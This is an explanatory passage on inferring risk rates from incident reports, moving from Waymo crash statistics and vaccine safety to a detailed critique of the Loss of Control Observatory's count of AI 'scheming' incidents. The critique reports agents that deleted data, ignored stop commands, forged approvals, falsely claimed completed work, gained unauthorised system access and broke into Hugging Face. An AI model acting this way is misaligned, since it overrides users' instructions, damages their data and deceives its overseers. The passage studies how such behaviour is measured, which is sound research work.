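Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, publishes its miles by city. Its data cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, or 82% fewer. They had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. In a September analysis, Waymo (2026) estimated that its cars had prevented 841 injury-causing crashes over those miles.

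The human figure comes from police records and official mileage estimates for the same cities. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that last adjustment, the human figure would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

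Since Waymo has an interest in the result, the independent study is important. Teoh and colleagues read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or famous name. On this measure, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) gives 81% for injury crashes, close to the company's own figure. The two analyses differ much more by city:

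| | Waymo: injury crashes, through June 2026 | Teoh and colleagues: police-reportable crashes, through 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | slightly more (few miles) |
| **All cities studied** | **82% fewer** | **68% fewer** |

San Francisco is Waymo's best large city in one analysis and its worst in the other. One likely reason is that Waymo compares its cars with human driving in the busy areas they mostly serve, while Teoh and colleagues used human driving across the whole urban area. The choice of which crashes to include may also contribute. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that San Francisco's result may reflect inconsistent judgments about which crashes people report.

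As that headline implies, critics also object to using average human drivers as the standard. That average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and a regulator might reasonably ask for more than an improvement on it. Another objection, which Quartz (2026) relays, is that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The results don't apply to motorways, country roads or snow.

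The crash reports may also be incomplete. Consumer Reports complained in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) that the amended order does little about companies that fail to report. Waymo replies that a robotaxi with its sensors running is unlikely to miss an injury crash. The mileage data have a larger gap because no national rule requires companies to disclose them. Waymo was the only company that Teoh and colleagues could compare with human drivers, and a company with a worse record has good reason to withhold its mileage.

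None of these objections comes close to explaining an 82% difference in injury crashes on the streets where Waymo operates. But this figure compares Waymo with human drivers, so it does not show whether Waymo's cars are getting safer. Showing that would require Waymo's injury crash rate for each year on the same kinds of road.

### Doses and expected cases in drug safety

Drug regulators divide the number of reports by the number of doses whenever they can. The 21 confirmed cases of anaphylaxis described above, for example, followed about 1.9 million first doses of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine, or 11 cases per million doses. This is a reporting rate, which includes only reported cases, but it can be compared with the rates for other vaccines if people report reactions to them about as readily.

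For illnesses that also occur without the drug, regulators use **observed-to-expected analysis**. They calculate how many cases would have occurred anyway:

**expected cases = people exposed × length of the time window × usual rate of the illness**

If two million people receive a vaccine and an illness normally strikes 10 in 100,000 people a year, about 4 of them would fall ill in a given week anyway. If regulators receive 30 reports of the illness in the week after vaccination, the ratio of reported to expected cases is about 8, which is strong evidence of a problem even if many cases went unreported. A ratio below 1 is weak evidence of safety, because underreporting could produce it. For myocarditis, the heart inflammation described above, Oster and colleagues found about 106 reports per million second Pfizer doses among boys aged 16 and 17, compared with the one or two cases normally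 expected in a week.

Waymo makes the same kind of comparison. Its cars had about 180 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance, a ratio of 0.18. The low ratio is good evidence of safety only because Waymo has to report its injury crashes.

Applying the method to chatbots shows why individual suicides are weak evidence of overall risk. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If 100 million Americans use a chatbot every week, about 270 of them would die by suicide in an average week at that rate, even if chatbots had no influence. The fact that someone used a chatbot shortly before dying by suicide therefore doesn't show that the chatbot did harm, though the content of their conversations may.

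A proper analysis would match death records with company logs and count the users who died by suicide within a week of a conversation. If it found 400, the ratio of observed to expected deaths would be about 1.5. This could mean that chatbots contribute to suicide or that people in distress use them more, so the expected number should be based on people with similar histories. If the matching missed half of the deaths, the ratio would drop to 0.74 and chatbots would appear to save lives. No AI company is known to have published such an analysis.

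### An index for insurers

Insurers want a figure for all of AI comparable to road deaths per mile. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* tries to build one by dividing an index of incidents by an index of use, both set to 1 in 2023.

The incident index averages four series: AIID entries about generative AI, lawsuits about it, and disclosures from OpenAI and from Anthropic, such as banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The use index averages ChatGPT's weekly users, Gemini's monthly users, daily messages to ChatGPT, tokens processed, and companies' spending on access to models, which counts double. By 2025 the incident index reached 3.8 and the use index 19.3, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% in two years.

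The report acknowledges biases in its incident index. Press attention raises the number of AIID entries as AI spreads, but incidents may also go unreported as they become routine. The researchers suspect that the second bias is much larger, in which case the rate has fallen by less than 80%. Company disclosures bias the index in the opposite direction, because they also rise when detection improves. The number of lawsuits depends on which cases lawyers think they can win. The researchers also removed a single bulk action by OpenAI that would have made up over 80% of its voluntary moderation measures in 2024.

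To test the result, the researchers recalculated the ratio without one or two of the series at a time, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. It rose sharply in the version that left out both AIID and the lawsuits, where only the companies' disclosures remained. They attribute this partly to missing data for 2023, but it means that the fall depends on two series that people compile slowly. AIID depends heavily on one editor, and courts take time, so neither series could easily have grown nineteenfold even if incidents had. Dividing almost any hand-compiled list by AI use would show a steep fall.

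If the harm rate stayed level, the share of incidents that the index captures must also have fallen by about 80%. That is a large drop, but it is possible for AIID because its number of editors did not keep pace with the number of AI users.

The only comparison in the report that uses data from only one company shows a much smaller change. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew by a factor of 5.1 and daily messages to ChatGPT by a factor of 5.8, so the number per message fell by about 12%. If OpenAI got better at detecting violations that year, violations per message fell by more than 12%.

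## Worked example: the rise in loss-of-control reports, 2025 to 2026

In spring 2026, news outlets reported a sharp rise in AI systems defying their users. Common Dreams, an American news site, wrote that chatbots were disobeying commands "nearly five times as often as they did in October". The claim is based on data from the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The nearly fivefold rise was in the number of incidents the Observatory found in posts on X. Its researchers published their method in enough detail for outsiders to apply each of the checks to that number.

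### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for cases of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what the user or developer wants. They also included behaviour that was only covert or only in conflict with those wishes, so an agent that openly ignored an instruction could count. Incidents didn't have to cause harm to be included. Typical cases involve agents that deleted data without permission, kept going after the user told them to stop, forged the user's approval, or claimed to have done work they hadn't done.

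The search had four steps:

1. A program searched X for posts that mention AI and include either an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. The posts also had to contain a word connected with misbehaviour, such as "deceive" or "glitch", or an expression of shock, such as "yikes" or a skull emoji. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 it collected 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap language model removed the clearly irrelevant posts, with instructions to keep borderline ones. It kept 183,420, or 5.4%.
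3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read these posts and their images and scored each from 0 to 9 for how strongly it showed such behaviour. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more.
4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

They then compared the first 32 days with the last 32. Subtracting both from the totals gives figures for the 88 days in between.

| | 12 Oct to 12 Nov | 13 Nov to 8 Feb | 9 Feb to 12 Mar |
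|---|---|---|---|
| Screened posts | 31,159 | 98,812 | 53,449 |
| Incidents | 65 | 314 | 319 |
| Screened posts per day | 974 | 1,123 | 1,670 |
| Incidents per day | 2.0 | 3.6 | 10.0 |
| Incidents per 1,000 screened posts | 2.1 | 3.2 | 6.0 |

Incidents grew 4.9-fold between the first month and the last, while screened posts grew 1.7-fold. The daily number of incidents almost doubled between the first month and the middle period, then nearly tripled by the last month.

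### How many of the incidents could be false

A post can mislead the Observatory in several ways. Someone may have doctored the screenshot or left out the instructions that produced the behaviour. The AI may have made an ordinary mistake, such as misunderstanding which folder to empty, or the post may show an experiment. A link to a shared conversation is hard to fake, but agents often work outside chatbot websites, where a screenshot may be the only evidence.

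The researchers told the scoring model to choose the lower score when uncertain and to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. Such instructions help, but models don't always follow them. Opus 4.6 was supposed to give 0 to any post without a transcript, yet one of the published examples shows an email exchange instead, which the researchers judged authentic.

The 895 posts are 0.49% of the 183,420 that the model scored. If the model wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to one irrelevant post in 205, it would have flagged about 895 posts with no real cases among them.

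The researchers tested nine language models by comparing their scores for 52 posts with those of two experts. Opus 4.6 came closest to the experts' joint score, with an agreement of 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. This comparison favors the model because the joint score was mostly an average of the two experts' scores, and averaging removes some of each person's error. The researchers also used the same 52 posts both to choose the best model and to measure its agreement with the experts.

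Even if all 52 posts had been irrelevant and the model had rejected every one, its true error rate could still have been as high as 5.6%, more than ten times the 0.49% needed to account for all 895 posts. The test would have needed about 600 irrelevant posts, all correctly rejected, to show that the rate was below 0.49%, and about 6,000 to show that fewer than a tenth of the 895 were irrelevant.

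The scores also leave room for doubt. Of the 698 incidents, 516 (about three quarters) scored exactly 5, and only 30 scored 7 or more. The scoring guide allows a 5 when the evidence is partial or there are some credibility concerns. Under the same guide, a post that scores 4 is "not reliable enough to report as a scheming incident", so a slightly stricter model would have removed many of the incidents.

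### What a constant error rate can't explain

Posts wrongly counted as incidents can inflate a total without creating a trend. In the worst case, all 65 incidents in the first month were false, an error rate of 65 in 31,159 screened posts, or 0.21%. At that rate, the 53,449 posts screened in the last month would produce about 112 false incidents. The Observatory found 319 incidents, which leaves 207 unexplained. The 65 could have been low by chance, but even if the model would normally produce 83 false incidents in a month like the first, the last month would have about 142, leaving 177 unexplained.

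If some but not all of the first month's incidents were false, and the error rate per screened post stayed constant, the true rise would be steeper than the published one. False incidents would have grown only as fast as the number of screened posts. For example, if 30 of the first month's 65 incidents were false, about 51 of the later 319 would be too. Real incidents would then have grown from 35 to 268, more than sevenfold.

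This argument fails if the mix of posts changed. The model probably makes few mistakes on memes and political complaints, and many more on screenshots of agents at work, where an agent's error can look the same as disobedience. The numbers below are invented, except for the totals of posts and incidents. The error rate for each type of post is the same in both months.

| | First month | Last month |
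|---|---|---|
| Screenshots of agents at work | 1,000 | 5,900 |
| Wrongly accepted (5%) | 50 | 295 |
| Other screened posts | 30,159 | 47,549 |
| Wrongly accepted (0.05%) | 15 | 24 |
| **False incidents** | **65** | **319** |

In this example, agent screenshots go from 3% of screened posts to 11%, and none of the rise is real. The actual rise can't be entirely false, because some of the incidents are well documented. Scott Shambaugh himself confirmed the only incident that scored 8, in which an agent published a blog post about him. But a smaller shift of the same kind is likely, since many more people were using agents by February. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that telling disobedience from incompetence is perhaps their most fundamental difficulty, and they concede that poor understanding of instructions could explain several of the more harmful cases.

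The remedy is to apply the random audit described earlier to the incidents instead of the screened posts. Someone could check all 65 from the first month and a random 100 of the 319 from the last, partly by writing to the people who posted them. Even if all 65 were real, the number of real incidents would have increased as long as more than about 20% of the 319 were real. If 80% of the first month's incidents and 50% of the last month's were real, the number would have roughly tripled, from 52 to about 160. A quicker check, which needs no new research, is to count the 182 incidents that scored 6 or more by month. If their monthly number rose as steeply as the total, cases near the cutoff could not be the cause of the rise.

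### Whether merging errors matter

The researchers merged the posts in three stages. Software first grouped posts whose summaries used similar words, which turned the 895 posts into 809 groups. It then merged groups that mentioned the same product and the same kind of action, such as "Claude" and deleting data, if all their posts fell within 60 days and the summaries had at least a little wording in common. That left 690 groups. Finally, the researchers reviewed every group of three or more posts and corrected some, which raised the total to 698. They describe this stage as manual, although they also list Claude Opus 4.6 as the software used for it.

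The merging was necessary because one story, about an agent that deleted a user's emails, accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. That story and eight other widely shared ones accounted for 152 of the 197 posts that the merging removed.

The review made mistakes in both directions, at least by the standards used earlier for AIM. It correctly split a group of six posts about Claude deleting data, which came from six users and described different events. But it also split a group of five posts about Replit, a company whose coding agent had deleted data. One was a composite story about failures by several companies' agents, and two were later reports of deletions that other posts in the group already covered, so the five incidents represent two events. One of these appears to be a deletion that made the news in July 2025, three months before the data begin. The researchers split the group partly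 because it spanned 93 days, but they kept 11 posts about another deletion together although those posts spanned 90 days.

Missed duplicates of this sort almost certainly don't explain the trend. For them to do so, the last month's 319 incidents would have to describe only 65 events, about five incidents for each, and the first month would have to contain no duplicates. That is very unlikely, since the software managed to combine 112 posts about one story.

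Merging posts about separate incidents would have hidden some growth. The rule about product and action is more likely to do this when there are more posts, and nobody reviewed groups of two posts. But outside the nine widely shared stories, merging removed only 45 posts. If all 45 were separate incidents from the last month, the increase would be 5.6-fold instead of 4.9-fold.

### What the significance test shows

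Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the daily numbers of incidents in the first month, which had 65 incidents, and the last month, which had 319. They found a p-value of about 5 in a trillion, which means a difference this large would almost never arise by chance if the expected daily number had been the same in both months.

The test can't show why the numbers differ, because it uses only the daily counts. An increase due entirely to false posts or more eager posting would give the same p-value. The test also treats each day as separate evidence, although one viral story can raise the count for two weeks.

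The researchers tried to account for changes in reporting by adding two daily counts to a regression: screened posts, and posts that combine AI with a negative reaction. Without these counts, the estimated growth in incidents was about 47% a month. Including them lowered the coefficient for time from 0.013 to 0.008 per day, which is about 27% growth a month, or 2.6-fold over the four months between the two periods. A version of the regression that allowed for more day-to-day variation gave a p-value of 0.006, which is still strong evidence of a rise but far weaker than a p-value of a few in a trillion.

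### What the 1.7 benchmark misses

The comparison with screened posts shows that incidents grew faster than talk about AI misbehaviour. The researchers also want to use it as a proxy for changes in reporting, but it is a poor one.

Most screened posts are not first-hand reports. They include complaints, jokes and general alarm because the first model was told to let borderline posts through, and 99.5% of screened posts scored below 5. The count depends on how often users whose agents misbehave post screenshots, and that rate could triple while the total volume of discussion grew by a factor of 1.7.

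The two best-known stories in the data, the blog post about Shambaugh and the deleted emails, are a plausible trigger for such a change. Both spread in February 2026, during the final month. A developer who read that someone else's agent had wiped an inbox may well have shared a similar experience that they would not have mentioned in October. Drug regulators would call this stimulated reporting. The Observatory could look for it by plotting daily incidents around 12 February, when the Shambaugh story began to spread, and around the days when the email story spread widely.

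The benchmark also doesn't account for how people use the models. Companies released many new agent products during the study. The researchers list the agent framework OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 in November, GPT-5.2-Codex in December, five more models in February and March, and, with Opus 4.6, a feature for running agents in teams. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. Half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Someone who lets an agent run commands all day gives it far more chances to disobey than someone who asks a chatbot ten questions.

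Nobody has published the number of agent sessions for these months, so the rate of misbehaviour per session is unknown. This table uses the tipping-point calculation described earlier to show what different assumptions would imply. It divides the factor of 4.9 by invented growth factors for use and for posting, and assumes that the share of false incidents did not change.

| Growth in agent use | Growth in the share of cases that users post | Resulting rate of misbehaviour per use |
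|---|---|---|
| none | none | 4.9 times as high |
| 2-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.6 times as high |
| 3-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.1 times as high |
| 4-fold | 2-fold | 0.6 times as high |

*Common Dreams* described how often the systems disobey, which fits only the first row. Shaffer Shane and colleagues were more careful. They listed more capable models, wider use of agents, new reporting habits and a greater tendency to misbehave as possible causes of the rise, and wrote that their method can't reliably track changes in that tendency.

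### What the claim about severity rests on

In August 2026 the Observatory added that its cases were becoming more severe. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that a growing share of cases received a higher severity rating because of the degree of deception or misalignment. The Observatory stressed that most incidents had caused no significant harm.

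The published score, from 0 to 9, mainly measures the strength of the evidence. A well-documented minor incident is supposed to score higher than a dramatic claim with no proof. Severity affects the score only near the top, where a 7 requires multi-step disobedience or notable concealment and an 8 requires something worse. If the August claim rests on this score, the rise could be due simply to people posting longer and clearer logs.

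The scoring model also grades each post separately for misalignment, covertness and harm, from "none" to "very high". The severity claim may come from the grades for misalignment and covertness, which would be a better basis. But one model still assigns them after reading one post, and an agent that works for hours has more opportunity to deceive in several steps than one that works for a minute. The severity of a typical case would then grow as people assign longer tasks.

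*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by an AI evaluation group, has a better scale for the behaviour itself. It rates each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what the agent did to avoid detection). In 25 of the cases the agent did both, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent in the list effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence in its logs. To test the Observatory's claim, someone could apply a scale like this to each month's cases and report the number at each level instead of the share.

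The reported severity also grew as others retold the story. The machine-written explanation in the OECD's AIM entry for the July figures lists injury to people through cyberattacks among the harms. It also describes the incidents as direct and significant harm, although the Observatory had said that most of them were not.

### The jump in July 2026

The Observatory's latest published figures date from late August 2026. It recorded 306 incidents in July, up 93.67% from 158 in June, according to Daily News' *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*. The total had reached 1,664, and other outlets attribute more than 1,600 to 2026 alone. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) called the level a record.

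July was not a record if the method hadn't changed. The paper counted 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March, or 10.0 a day, and July had 9.9 a day. The rise in July looks large because June was low. Subtracting June and July from the total of 1,664 leaves 1,200 incidents, or 240 a month if they all fell between January and May. Some of the 1,200 may belong to August, but more than 400 would have to for the January to May average to fall to June's level. These figures fit a count that rose steeply until March, then levelled off, with a dip in June. Use of agents almost certainly kept growing during those months, so either misbehaviour per use fell or people became less inclined to post about it.

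Publicity is an obvious possible explanation for the rise from June to July. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and on 21 July it and OpenAI attributed the attack to OpenAI's models. A detailed timeline followed on 27 July, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology. Fortune (2026) noted on 24 July that neither company had given the exact date of the attack, but testing for an effect of publicity requires only the date when people heard about it. The break-in itself arose from a test, so under the Observatory's rules it should not be counted.

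The monthly totals can't show whether the increase began before or after 16 July. If June's pace of 5.3 incidents a day had continued until then, the first 15 days of July would have had about 79 incidents. The remaining 227 would fall in the last 16 days, at 14.2 a day, or 2.7 times June's pace. If the pace had instead risen at the start of July and stayed there, the first 15 days would have had about 148. Chance would usually move these figures by no more than 18 and 24 respectively, so the two possibilities would be easy to tell apart. The Observatory has the date of each post and could settle the question by counting the incidents from 1 to 15 July.

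A low number for early July would make publicity the likely cause of the rise, though a new product launched in the same fortnight could also explain it. A high number would rule out the Hugging Face story as the cause, leaving increased use, earlier publicity and worse behaviour by AI systems as possible causes.

### The researchers' defence and the data that would decide

Shaffer Shane and colleagues present the posts they collected as "one signal within a broader intelligence picture", to be combined with experiments, companies' monitoring data and reports to regulators. They compare the Observatory with Britain's Yellow Card scheme. The comparison is fair as long as readers also apply the regulator's warnings about Yellow Card totals to the Observatory's.

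The Observatory works well as a source of signals. Within days, it finds cases that newspapers ignore, and the researchers report that the AI Incident Database (AIID) had only a small fraction of them. Atherton reported 148 AIID entries from May to July 2026, fewer than half the Observatory's number for July alone, though many of the Observatory's cases wouldn't meet AIID's rule on harm. Tommy Shaffer Shane, the paper's lead author, argued in August against assuming that such behaviour is confined to laboratories, because "there is evidence that they already are" happening outside them, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). The posts support this claim well, since a few confirmed cases are enough to prove it.

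Only the companies hold the data needed to show that agents misbehave more often per use. A company could draw 100,000 agent sessions at random from October 2025 and 100,000 from March 2026, run the same detector over both, and have people check everything it flagged. If this confirmed 20 cases in October and 24 in March, the rate would hardly have changed, and most of the Observatory's rise would come from increased use and reporting. If it confirmed 20 and 98, the rate would have risen as fast as the Observatory's count.

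Companies can do this kind of search. IST reports that after the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic went through 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. That is a rate of about one in 23,500 for tests, not for customers' use. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that companies still decide how, when and what they report. Outsiders therefore sometimes learn how many incidents a company found, but very rarely how many runs or uses it checked.

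Company logs would also not capture everything, because people can run openly available models on their own computers, where no developer sees what the agent does. Matias and Zhang, who want incident reporting that is independent of the large developers, cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. For these agents, users' posts may remain the main evidence. Estimating how often the agents misbehave would require surveying a random sample of users about what their agents did, including users who had nothing to report.
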